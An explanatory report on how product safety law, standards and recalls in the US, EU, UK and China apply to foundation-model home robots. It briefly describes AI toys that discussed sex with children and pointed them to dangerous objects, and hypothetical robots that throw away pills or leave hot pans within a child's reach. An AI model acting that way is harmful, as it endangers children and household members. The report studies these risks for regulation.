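# How product safety law and recalls apply to home robots run by foundation models

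## Home robots that run on foundation models, and how product safety law works

A general-purpose home robot moves around a home and handles objects in it, for example by picking up toys, folding towels or opening doors. Robot vacuum cleaners have done a single household job for more than twenty years, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote in advance. The newer general-purpose robots are mostly humanoids, with two arms and two legs, and their behaviour comes from a foundation model. This is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks, in this case including controlling a robot. Several companies began taking orders or running home trials in 2025.

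Product safety law requires businesses to sell safe goods and to fix the problem when goods already in people's homes turn out to be dangerous. Legislators wrote most of it with toasters, cots and power tools in mind. It also covers home robots, but some of its rules are a poor fit for a robot whose behaviour comes from a trained model and changes whenever the maker updates that model.

### How the robot works

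Home robots that run on foundation models usually use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and instructions in words and outputs robot movements. A traditional factory arm repeats a programmed path, but a vision-language-action model computes the path from the camera images. The same instruction therefore produces different movements in different kitchens, and the manufacturer has not seen most of those movements in advance.

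Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, has published one of the more detailed descriptions of the layers involved. *Helix*, which covers the first version of its model, describes a slow layer for goals and a fast one for movement, and *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third underneath. The slowest layer, System 2, interprets the scene and the owner's words and sets goals such as carrying the bowls to the counter. It passes these goals down as strings of numbers, not sentences. System 1 combines those numbers with input from head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors and joint sensors, and outputs a target for every joint in the body 200 times a second. System 0 turns the targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot upright.

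In an older robot, that bottom layer, the low-level controller, would have been ordinary code. Figure made it a trained model too, replacing 109,504 lines of code with a network of 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network learned in simulation to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human motion.

1X, which makes a humanoid called NEO, has divided the work a little differently. Segal's *1X*, an investor's profile of the company from September 2025, describes a 160-million-parameter control model named Redwood and a separate language model that turns the owner's speech into structured input for Redwood.

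Robot engineers usually also add safety functions, which are simple mechanisms that limit how hard and how fast a joint can move and stop the robot when a reading goes out of bounds. They keep these mechanisms separate from the main controller so that the limits hold even when the controller's output is wrong. It is unclear how far the home humanoids follow this practice. Figure says System 0 itself keeps motion safe and stable, and its account of Helix 02 describes no separate limiter. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) lists "safety-critical functions" among the jobs of the robot's onboard AI computer, but the phrase could mean several things.

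Both companies disclose more about their robots' bodies. Figure put foam around the pinch points of Figure 03, its current robot, and covered it in soft textiles. NEO has a soft polymer body and weighs about 30 kg, according to the company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). Softness helps when a robot bumps into someone, but much less when it is carrying a kettle or something heavy. NEO can lift more than 68 kg, over twice its own weight.

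When the model cannot do a job, a person, often an employee of the maker, can control the robot from a distance. This is called teleoperation. NEO's owners will be able to book a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it cannot yet do, and the session also helps the robot learn the chore. Abdullahi, in *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, expects the first robots to depend on teleoperation for part of their work. Anyone investigating an accident therefore has to find out whether the model or a person was controlling the robot at the time.

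The fast layers have to run on the robot, because a dropped connection would otherwise leave it unable to balance. According to Segal, Redwood ran entirely on NEO's own processor, while the language model that parsed speech ran elsewhere. By April 2026, 1X was describing an onboard Nvidia computer that handled perception, reasoning and decisions without heavy use of the cloud. The maker can change most of these layers through over-the-air updates, which send new software or model weights to the robot over its network connection. The table shows the general pattern, but individual products will differ from it.

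| Part | What it does | Where it runs | Can an over-the-air update change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and goal model | Interprets speech and the scene, sets goals | On the robot or in the cloud | Yes |
| Movement model | Turns images and goals into joint targets | On the robot | Yes |
| Low-level controller | Keeps balance, drives the motors | On the robot | Yes, whether it is code or a trained network |
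| Safety functions | Cap force and speed, stop the robot | On the robot | Limits in software, yes; wired circuits, no |
| Teleoperation | Lets a person steer | At the operator's desk, over the network | The software, yes; the operator's habits, no |
| Body | Sets weight, padding and maximum strength | On the robot | No |

When a robot's model runs in the cloud, the model's developer can replace it without sending anything to the robot, so two robots with identical onboard software may behave differently from one week to the next.

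### What is on sale and what is in homes

1X opened orders for NEO on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 for early delivery or $499 a month for a subscription that ships later. In five days it booked 10,000 robots, its entire planned output for the first year. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company's order page listed a refundable $200 deposit, so a booking was not yet a sale.

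It is hard to establish whether any paying customer has a NEO, but the evidence suggests that in early November 2026 the only homes with one belonged to staff and testers. Segal's profile mentions "initial consumer deployments", but it dates from before orders opened, and the deployments it describes were with staff and early test users. In April 2026 1X promised to ship the first robots that year, but said those then leaving the production line were going to its own team for development and testing in homes. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* also gave the end of the year as the deadline for private deliveries. On 3 November Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming" and described 1X employees using a spare NEO head to run their televisions.

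Figure is at a similar stage. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, an essay on the gaps in US regulation, says the company placed Figure 03 in homes for early testing in late 2025. Figure's launch announcement for the robot gives no price. As of March 2026, the humanoid that a household could order and receive was the R1 from the Chinese maker Unitree, which cost $4,900 and was delivered in weeks. Ingold calls it "home-capable" but names no household chore it can do. Tesla's Optimus is further off. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that outside customers will get it around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs.

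Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. But theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Private homes are still a small and early part of the market, so regulators have very little injury data from them.

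In September 2026, Figure tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robots had never entered. The chores were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). A version of the model that was not pretrained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour had a 9% success rate.

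*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that a living-room trial passed only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and that a single safety intervention by a human made the trial a failure. The robots had practised the same chores in other places, so the test measured how well a learned skill carries over to an unfamiliar house. The 44% failure rate does not measure danger, because it includes both toys left under the sofa and moments when someone had to step in, which are entirely different events for product safety.

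### Product safety law in outline

Some duties apply before a product goes on sale and others apply afterwards. Before release, the maker has to work out how the product could hurt someone, including through foreseeable misuse, meaning use the maker did not intend but could reasonably have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. It should then remove dangers through design where it can, add safeguards against those that remain, and warn about any that are still left.

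In the European Union, a maker of machinery must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This is a check, by the maker or an outside body, that the product meets EU requirements. In the United States, no agency approves ordinary household products in advance. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for most household products, enforces mandatory standards for some types of goods, but according to Ingold, it had finalised none for AI-enabled consumer robots as of March 2026.

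Makers must monitor the safety of their products after selling them. This post-market monitoring is the systematic collection and analysis of safety information about products in use, such as complaints, repairs, accident reports and, for a connected robot, any data it sends back. Companies that learn of a danger must also tell the authorities. In the United States, makers, importers, distributors and retailers do this by filing a Section 15(b) report with the CPSC.

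A recall may follow, which in law means any corrective action on products already with consumers, whether repair, replacement, refund or return. A repair may be a software update. US companies usually agree the terms with the CPSC, but the agency can also order a remedy if it finds a substantial product hazard, meaning a defect or a breach of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public.

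A lawsuit for damages is separate from regulatory action. In a lawsuit, an injured person asks a court for money and has to prove both the harm and the product's part in causing it. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt. Suppose a robot pours boiling water over its owner's hand. The owner may sue, and the case will focus on how that burn happened. The CPSC would want to know whether every other robot with the same software could do the same thing, and it could press for a fix even if the owner had pulled the hand away in time. Both processes can happen at once, and a US maker that has complied with a federal safety rule can still lose in court.

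### Three assumptions under strain

Product safety law developed around goods that roughly met three conditions: the product doesn't change after sale, someone can locate a fault in it, and one manufacturer is responsible for all of it.

Home robots most obviously challenge product safety law's assumption that a product stays as it was sold. Ingold argues that the CPSC's frameworks suit products that remain substantially unchanged after they leave the factory, and notes that the agency acknowledges in its own reporting that testing before sale is insufficient when a product keeps learning after purchase. Phones and cars already receive updates, but an update to a robot can change it more. 华尔街见闻 explains that Figure built Helix 02 on an existing vision-language model but trained Helix 2.5 from random starting weights on its own data. A robot that moved from Helix 02 to Helix 2.5 would keep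 the same body but lose everything its previous controller had learned.

Regulators can drop this assumption and still keep control. Ingold cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets makers of medical software get advance approval for categories of later changes.

A physical fault such as a cracked weld is easy to locate. 1X can trace every NEO down to the individual component and the torque on its fastenings, so if a batch of motors overheats, it should be able to find each robot that contains one. A bad movement cannot be traced to a single part in the same way, because it may come from the training data, an odd instruction, glare on a worktop, or all of these together. An engineer also cannot read the 10 million parameters of Figure's System 0 the way one could read the code they replaced. Good logs would still show which layer issued the command and what the cameras recorded.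 That narrows the search and may be enough to justify a repair, but it does not explain why the robot moved as it did.

The idea that one maker is responsible for the whole product fits home robots better, at least for now. Figure develops its own robot and its own model, and 1X makes most of NEO's parts in-house. But NEO's computer comes from Nvidia, and Abdullahi describes its AI as a mix of 1X's technology and models from OpenAI. Ingold asks who would be liable for an injury: the hardware manufacturer, the developer of the foundation model, the company that combined them, or the owner who gave a vague command. The question matters most in a suit for damages, where each can blame the others. A regulator can usually start with the company whose name is on the robot, but that company may be unable to explain or repair a model that belongs to someone else.

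### Alignment and oversight

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers, users and the public intend. It overlaps with product safety, but the two are not the same. A battery fire is a safety failure in which the AI may have played no part. If a robot told to clear a table throws away the owner's pills with the crumbs, nothing in it is broken, but it has carried out the instruction in a way nobody wanted. Makers, users and the public can also want different things, as when an owner tells the robot to hold a struggling child still.

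Oversight is people's ability to notice when a system departs from what they intend and to correct it. AI researchers mostly discuss oversight as something developers do to a model during training and testing. Product safety law places similar duties on the seller of a finished machine. The seller must monitor how the machine behaves in use and repair it if it proves dangerous, and a public authority can require the seller to do so.

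## Which laws and standards cover a home robot

A robot sold to American households is a consumer product, and the CPSC can act if the robot is likely to injure people. The agency's authority over the model that controls the robot is less certain when the model is downloaded or runs on another company's servers. In the European Union, several laws apply to the robot, and how they apply depends largely on whether it counts as machinery or as a household appliance.

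### What counts as a consumer product in the United States

The CPSC gets most of its powers from the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972. The CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011), a staff compilation of the amended text, defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a business produces or distributes either for sale to a consumer for use in or around a home, in a school, in recreation "or otherwise", or for a consumer's personal use, consumption or enjoyment in the same settings.

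The definition of "consumer product" is broad, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* notes, but Congress excluded many goods that other agencies regulate, including cars, aircraft, food, drugs and medical devices. It also excluded articles that consumers do not customarily buy or use.

A robot that a household buys outright easily fits the Consumer Product Safety Act's definition of a consumer product. Even a humanoid designed for factories would probably fit once its maker started selling it to families. A House committee wrote in 1972 that an industrial product may lose its exclusion from that definition if the maker encourages consumers to buy or use it and a significant number of them are exposed to its hazards as a result. The committee's report is quoted in a court opinion attached to a CPSC legal letter (CPSC, 1978). If a robot is imported, as Unitree's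 R1 is, the Act also treats the importer as a manufacturer.

How a maker markets or designs a robot can change its legal category. If a maker promotes its humanoid for treating patients, the robot may become a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates. If the maker designs the robot mainly for children aged 12 or under, it becomes a children's product, and stricter rules apply.

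A robot rented by the month, as 1X plans to offer NEO, is a slightly harder case because nobody sells it to a consumer. The court opinion in the CPSC's letter deals with a similar problem. In 1977 the agency sued over the Zipper, a fairground ride with 12 cars on a rotating boom, after people fell when the doors came open. Its maker, Chance Manufacturing, replied that no individual consumer had ever bought a Zipper. The court held that the ride was a consumer product under the "personal use" half of the definition, because riders used it and were exposed to its dangers even though they did not own or control it.

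Someone renting NEO has a stronger claim to be its user than a passenger on the Zipper ride does. The ruling also suggests that teleoperation doesn't affect whether a robot is a consumer product, since fairground staff controlled the ride throughout. Congress later excluded rides permanently fixed to a site from the definition of a consumer product but kept mobile rides in it.

The robots that 1X has placed in its employees' homes for testing are harder to classify, because 1X could argue that it has not yet distributed them in commerce. The Act defines that as selling a product, delivering it for introduction into commerce, or holding it for sale or distribution after that introduction.

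### Model weights and cloud services

The definition does not mention software, so it is unsettled whether a file of model weights is an "article" or a "component part" of one. A lawyer for the CPSC would argue that the weights are as much a part of the robot as its motors, because the robot cannot move usefully without them. A model developer could respond by citing a line of cases about aluminium house wiring.

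In the 1979 case *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. Anaconda Company* (OpenJurist), the alleged fire hazard came from the design or installation of the whole wiring system, not from a defect in any component. *Navigating the Definition of Consumer Product* (Retail & Consumer Products Law, 2019) generalizes from the case that a company can argue a larger system is not a consumer product when an article's performance necessarily depends on that system's design, installation and operation. A model's weights depend on a larger system, since the same file might be harmless in one robot and dangerous in a stronger one.

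The comparison with house wiring is limited. Electricians build wiring into a house, and the courts were reluctant to treat part of a house as a consumer product, but a robot is sold as a finished article. Even if the model's weights are not themselves a product, the robot running them is, and the CPSC can treat a dangerous over-the-air update as a hazard in the robot.

The same reasoning applies to much of what a cloud service does. If NEO picks up a pan on instructions from a language model in a data centre and the pan scalds someone, the robot caused the injury. But the Act defines a manufacturer as someone who makes or imports a consumer product, and a company that only hosts a model may do neither. The CPSC can therefore regulate the robot and the company that sells it more easily than the company whose model generated the instruction.

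The agency's staff reached a similar view of AI in general in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021). The report notes that no statute directs or authorises the CPSC to regulate AI as such, but that products with AI built into them fall within its existing authority. The commissioners had neither reviewed nor accepted the report.

The staff worried about system failures, dangerous interactions among the system, its user and its surroundings, and products that change in response to data and over-the-air updates. They proposed checking whether a product contains AI, what the AI does, how it could affect consumers, and whether the product is still safe after the AI learns something new. Students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute had developed a method for detecting AI by looking for data sources, algorithms, computation and connections. This method would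 immediately identify a home humanoid. Checking whether a product is still safe after the AI learns is much harder, and the report contains no test for it. Speakers at a forum the staff held in March 2021 had already pointed out that a product that changes over time is difficult to evaluate after an accident.

### The limit to physical hazards

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on four toys with built-in AI chatbots. According to Retail & Consumer Products Law, the toys would discuss sex explicitly with children and tell them where to find dangerous objects at home. OpenAI cut off one of the toys, a teddy bear, from its service. As the model's supplier, it could act within days by closing an account, without any finding that the bear was defective.

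Three senators, Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey, wrote to the CPSC on 15 January 2026 to ask how it would protect children from such toys. They were concerned about children's creativity and understanding of healthy relationships, and about toys that collect sensitive information even when they seem to be off. The agency replied on 13 February. According to Conventus Law, it said it was neither equipped nor authorised to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm.

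Three days later, the acting chairman publicly repeated the position in a speech at the Toy Fair trade show, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Feldman, 2026). He said that the agency's mission had always concerned physical injury, and he excluded physical harm not proximately caused by a product's "physical characteristics or operation". He said the agency had enough authority within those limits to deal with toys that contain AI, though its data so far showed no injuries to children from AI in toys.

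This puts almost everything that matters about a chatbot in a teddy bear outside the CPSC's reach. A home robot is different because it can act on what it says. The agency would probably regard telling a child where the matches are as content, but if the robot fetches the matches, any resulting injury comes from its operation, even if the same model produced both the sentence and the movement. Feldman's wording does not settle cases in between, such as a robot that talks an elderly owner into climbing a ladder.

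The text of the Act is slightly broader than the speech, because it defines a risk of injury as a risk of "death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness", without the word "physical". A future commission could argue that serious mental illness qualifies, though Feldman is right that this would be new. For now, pressure to regulate non-physical harm comes mainly from the states. Maryland legislators proposed a bill in February 2026 that would require safety assessments of AI toys before sale, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. The bill covered devices marketed to children or used mainly by them, so it would usually not apply to a general household robot.

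In March 2026 the CPSC had no mandatory standard for AI-enabled home robots, and one looks unlikely to arrive soon. Feldman promised to withdraw what he called fear-based rulemakings and asked industry to set the standards for AI, pointing out that the Act favours voluntary standards. Toys are an exception because Congress made the industry's toy standard mandatory, but robots for adults have no equivalent mandatory standard.

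### How EU law divides up a robot

EU law has specific rules for particular kinds of product. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, covers risks from consumer goods that those rules leave out. It includes products supplied as part of a service, paid or free, so renting out a robot instead of selling it does not exempt it. Anyone assessing a product's safety under the regulation must consider its learning and predictive functions where relevant. The preamble also mentions the risk that connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) says it cannot evaluate that risk.

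The specific law most likely to cover a humanoid is the one on machinery. The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 19 January 2027. It has no rules on machine learning, and it usually lets the maker of a home robot carry out the conformity assessment itself. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces it on 20 January 2027. The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that a correction moved this date from 14 January, which some older guides still give.

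A home robot may not count as machinery. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment. The old Directive's exclusion mentioned only the low-voltage law, so adding Wi-Fi to an appliance could bring it back under machinery law. Under the new wording, a connected robot that counts as a household appliance would leave machinery law in January 2027, when the rules on machine learning take effect.

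The argument for treating a humanoid home robot as machinery seems stronger than the argument for treating it as an appliance, but the text of the new Regulation does not decide the point. EUbusiness reported that the Regulation covers consumer as well as industrial machinery, and mentioned robots by name. A maker could still argue that a robot sold for folding towels and loading dishwashers is an appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner. But the appliance category developed around machines with one job and a dedicated safety standard, and a humanoid that climbs stairs and lifts more than its own weight is very different from those machines.

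The AI Act adds another set of rules. It classes AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the relevant product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Until July 2026, high-risk AI in machinery was due to come directly under the Act's detailed requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved machinery to a different list in the Act, Section B of Annex I, so only a few of the Act's articles now apply to high-risk AI in machinery.

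Those requirements will apply to robots through machinery law instead. The Omnibus obliges the European Commission to write them into the Machinery Regulation, in rules that must apply by 2 August 2028. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks, concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

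| EU law | Role for a home robot | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive | Safety of the whole robot, if it is machinery | Until 19 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | The same, with new rules on self-evolving behaviour | From 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk AI rules added to the Machinery Regulation | Risk management, data, oversight and monitoring for AI with a safety role | By 2 August 2028 |
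| AI Act's own high-risk rules for products | Products outside machinery law, if an outside body must assess their safety | From 2 August 2028 |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Risks that the specific laws leave out | Since 13 December 2024 |

For about eighteen months, a robot can be fully subject to the Machinery Regulation while the regulation still lacks detailed rules for high-risk AI. Until machinery has its own standards, makers may use those written for the AI Act to show compliance. Those standards were not ready in April 2026, when *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) described most of them as working drafts. The AI Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply no matter who builds the model into a robot.

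If the robot is an appliance rather than machinery, it will probably fall outside the rules for high-risk AI. The law on radio equipment would then govern its safety, and the maker can assess that safety itself. Some radio products need an outside assessment, for instance of their use of the radio spectrum, but under the Omnibus, an assessment required only for reasons other than health and safety does not make a product's AI high-risk. Two similar humanoids could therefore face very different rules if one manufacturer successfully classified its robot as an appliance.

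### Which robots need an outside assessment

The Machinery Regulation lets makers assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess any machine learning system that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and performs a safety function. A safety function carries out a measure that protects against a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. The requirement applies whether the system is sold separately as a safety component or built into a machine. If it is built in, the outside body assesses only that system.

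Whether a robot needs outside assessment therefore depends on the part that protects people, which may not be the part that decides what the robot does. For example, a humanoid's vision-language-action model may control its arms while a separate circuit limits their force and stops them on contact. The model may choose a dangerous movement, but the circuit performs the safety function and does not learn, so the maker can assess the robot without an outside body. If a trained network determines when a person is too close and the arm must stop, an outside body has to examine that network.

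Figure's robot may or may not be covered. A regulator might decide that System 0, its trained balance network, performs a safety function, since a falling humanoid can hurt someone. Figure could reply that balance is simply part of walking, not a safety function. It could also argue that the network is not "self-evolving", because its weights may stay fixed between updates and the robot may learn nothing in the home. The Regulation is unclear on whether it covers a network that finished learning before sale.

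A maker that wants to avoid the outside assessment therefore has a good reason to put its safety functions in ordinary code or circuits. Safety engineers would mostly welcome that, because simple mechanisms are easier to test, but it also means nobody outside the company has to check the model that chooses the robot's actions. The Omnibus does little to change this. It treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even when the AI is meant only for convenience, and that describes a household movement model well. But the AI is high-risk only if machinery law requires an outside assessment.

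Some design rules apply no matter who assesses the machine. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety decisions, and the maker must keep the data for a year in case authorities ask for it. The Regulation also requires makers to consider the psychological stress that working close to a machine can cause. The rule on defined tasks will be difficult for companies that advertise a robot able to do nearly anything around the house, because they will have to write either a list of tasks or a general description that an inspector finds precise enough.

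The Omnibus also lets member states permit real-world trials of high-risk AI in machinery before it goes on sale. The company must first agree on a testing plan with the national authority. A European version of Figure's test in 30 rented homes might need such a plan, but only if the robot's AI met both conditions for being high-risk.

### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers power to write new product safety regulations, including rules on the software in a physical product, and to follow or depart from changes in EU law. The Act itself imposes few duties on robot makers. Until ministers use that power, older regulations on machinery and general product safety, derived from earlier EU directives, cover home robots in Great Britain.

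Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland still follows EU law on many goods. According to Northern Ireland Assembly documents, the Machinery Regulation will apply there from 20 January 2027, and the AI requirements that the Commission adds to it are due to follow. A company selling the same robot across the UK may therefore have to meet the EU's rules on self-evolving behaviour only in Northern Ireland.

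China has begun with a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, issued in 2026. It sets priorities in six areas, according to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026). The system lays out which technical standards to write, so its effect on a robot's safety will depend on those standards and on which of them the government makes compulsory. Liu notes that it does not set up regular reporting on where robots are in use. The system also matters abroad, because many of the cheaper humanoids come from Chinese factories and their makers will design for the Chinese market first.

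### What the technical standards test

All these systems rely heavily on technical standards. An American maker can use them to show that it took reasonable care, and a European maker can use recognised standards to show that it meets the law. Three standards are especially relevant to home humanoids, though none was written with vision-language-action models in mind.

ISO 13482, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2014, is the standard that most closely fits home robots. It covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots" that move around and handle objects. Its requirements address batteries, sharp edges, collisions, instability, navigation errors and the reliability of safety controls, and assessors check compliance by inspection, measurement and practical tests. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more widely. Accounts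 conflict on whether the new edition came out in 2025, so a maker should confirm with ISO which edition is current before paying for certification.

Unusually for a standard of its age, ISO 13482 also lists incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard. The maker must either make the decisions more reliable or limit the harm that a wrong one can do. This approach works for a robot that chooses between a few known actions. But a foundation model can respond to any sentence in any home, and the standard has no procedure for sampling that range of behaviour or for deciding how many successful trials are enough to show that the robot's decisions are reliable.

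Engineers usually make a robot safe by cutting power to its motors, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto a child. ISO began work on ISO 25785-1 because of this problem. The standard covers robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels, but only in industrial settings, where an employer can train staff and keep visitors away. A family can do little of that, so a pass under ISO 25785-1 would be useful evidence about a robot's risk of falling but weak evidence about its safety around a toddler or a dog.

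UL 3300, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots in homes and businesses. It includes tests for fire, electric shock, unsafe charging, instability and excessive force, and takes account of children and other vulnerable people near the robot. When it was still provisional, CPSC staff listed it in their 2021 report among the efforts they hoped to build on. UL has since issued it as a full standard, but it remains voluntary.

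Most of these tests concern what the robot's body can do to a person, such as whether an arm stops when it touches someone or a battery catches fire. They cannot show whether the robot will put a hot pan within a toddler's reach or mix cleaning products that together give off poisonous gas, both of which it can do gently and without losing its balance. A certificate also describes the robot as the laboratory tested it. If the maker replaces the movement model a month later, the results for batteries and padding should still hold, but any result that depended on the old model's behaviour may not.

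## When a robot's behaviour counts as a defect

A robot that leaves a hot pan within a toddler's reach may have working motors and cameras and a model that did what its training led it to do. No mandatory standard covers home robots, so the CPSC can order a remedy only if that behaviour counts as a serious enough defect. EU authorities apply a differently worded test, which is whether the product is safe.

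### A hot pan once in a million tasks

Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots in homes and each does 20 kitchen tasks a day, or 73 million tasks a year in total. A robot leaves a hot pan within a child's reach once in every million tasks. The maker then sends an over-the-air update that makes the robots clear the hob faster but raises the rate to one in 100,000. These rates are invented, but the fleet size is realistic, since 1X took bookings for 10,000 robots in five days.

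| | One in a million | One in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Events across the fleet in a year | About 73 | About 730 |
| Average time between events | 5 days | 12 hours |
| Average wait for any one robot | 137 years | 14 years |
| Homes with at least one event in a year | 0.7% | 7% |

Most owners would call the robot reliable at either rate. At the lower rate, a household could own its robot for years without seeing the mistake. Most mistakes would also be harmless, because the pan would cool or an adult would move it. If one mistake in 50 burned a child, one or two children a year would be burned before the update and about 15 after it.

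### The American definition of a defect

The US test for a defect is in *Substantial Product Hazard Reports*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulation that explains when companies must tell the agency about a danger. Its section on defects, 16 CFR 1115.4, begins with the dictionary meaning, which is a flaw that makes a product weak, unable to work or inadequate for its purpose. A product has a manufacturing defect if it left the factory different from its design. A product made exactly as planned can still have a design defect if the design presents a risk of injury. Faulty warnings or instructions also count as defects.

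One of the regulation's examples is a kite made of material that conducts electricity. If the kite can reach a power line while someone holds the other end, it may electrocute them. The CPSC calls this a design defect, even though the factory made no mistake and the material is part of what makes the kite attractive.

Another example is an exhaust fan for home garages. The seller advertises that it switches on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level, but it doesn't. The CPSC treats the fan as defective even though the cause of the failure is unknown, because people rely on it to remove the fumes.

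Foundation models' failures are often hard to explain, but the fan example suggests that the CPSC could find a defect in a robot without identifying which of a network's millions of parameters caused the bad movement. The agency would have to show that the robot fails at something its users rely on it to do.

The comparison is limited because the fan doesn't do its one advertised job, whereas the robot puts the pan somewhere safe 999,999 times in a million. The maker's promises also matter. A company that advertises its robot as safe around small children invites parents to rely on it as garage owners rely on the fan. A company that says little about children has made a weaker promise, although it is still selling a machine that cooks in family homes.

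These criteria apply only to the CPSC's own enforcement. A court hearing a damages claim may use a different test.

### What to compare trained behaviour with

An investigator looks for a manufacturing defect by comparing the product with its design, which is simple when the design is a drawing with measurements. But the developer of a vision-language-action model chooses the training data, network structure and training goal, and never writes down most of the resulting behaviour. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey of 324 such models, describes foundation models as having skills well beyond their designers' initial intentions. The designers probably did not specify limits for skills they did not intend.

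A longer specification would only partly help. In *SayDo*, a study of AI models controlling a simulated robot, Alt (2026) argues that no specification of safe behaviour can list every context. For example, moving a knife off a chopping board is helpful, but not if the only free surface is a child's toy box.

An investigator could use several substitutes for the missing specification. Advertisements and instructions show what the maker led people to expect. The maker's release tests show what it considered good enough, so a robot that would now fail them has arguably departed from its design. After an update, the previous version shows what the same hardware could do with different weights. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation requires a defined task for self-evolving machines, which would give inspectors a written account of what the robot is meant to do.

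Treating the behaviour as a design defect is easier. The CPSC then has to show that the design presents a risk of injury, and the maker's intentions matter much less. The regulation expressly covers injuries that result from a product's operation or from its failure to operate as intended. A robot that leaves pans in the wrong place could fit either description.

### One fault in 10,000 robots

Every robot running the same version of a model has the same weights, so a fault in those weights is present in all of them, whereas a bad weld at the factory affects only some units. All 10,000 robots in the example would tend to leave the pan within reach under similar conditions, perhaps when the worktop is full and there is a low table nearby. The 73 events show where those conditions happened to occur, not which robots are faulty. Exchanging one of those 73 robots for a new one with the same software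 would therefore not help its owner.

The conductive kite is a close analogy. Every kite of that type conducts electricity, and although very few ever touch a power line, the CPSC treats the design as defective without waiting for one to do so.

A robot is less predictable than a kite because many models choose their outputs partly at random. Alt ran each test ten times with every object in the same position, and the same model sometimes acted safely in one run and dangerously in the next. This makes an accident harder to reproduce, but the whole fleet still shares the fault, since each robot has the same chance of making the mistake. This would no longer be true if robots kept learning in their owners' homes, because their weights would then differ.

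### When a risk is acceptable

Not every dangerous product is defective. The regulation gives the example of a knife, whose sharp blade can badly injure someone. The CPSC accepts that risk because the same sharpness makes the knife useful, and its usefulness outweighs the risk.

In less obvious cases, the Consumer Product Safety Commission may weigh how useful and necessary the product is, what kind of injury it could cause, who is exposed, how obvious the danger is, whether warnings would reduce it, and whether misuse is foreseeable. It may also consider its own experience, court decisions and anything else relevant.

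A robot maker would want to use the knife argument, but its success would depend largely on how the maker describes the relevant aspect of the robot. The maker could say the aspect is learned, general-purpose control, which lets the robot work in a kitchen it has never seen but occasionally makes it put something in the wrong place. On that description, the risk can't be separated from the usefulness. The CPSC could describe the aspect more narrowly as leaving hot pans within reach of children, which has no use.

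The narrower description seems more convincing. Even under the broad one, the maker would have to show that the benefit outweighs the risk. The kite example suggests that it is not enough for the benefit and the risk to come from the same feature. The kite's material makes it both beautiful and dangerous, and the CPSC still considers it defective.

The other factors mostly count against the robot too. Its danger is less obvious than a knife's, because an owner cannot tell which of the next million tasks will go wrong and will probably stop checking after the first few hundred go well. A warning not to let the robot cook when children are at home might reduce the risk, but it would remove much of a family's reason to buy the robot.

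### From a defect to a substantial product hazard

The CPSC must also find that the defect creates a substantial risk of injury to the public before it can order a remedy. Under 16 CFR 1115.12(g), it considers the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products, the severity of the risk and anything else relevant, and any one of these can be enough to support that finding.

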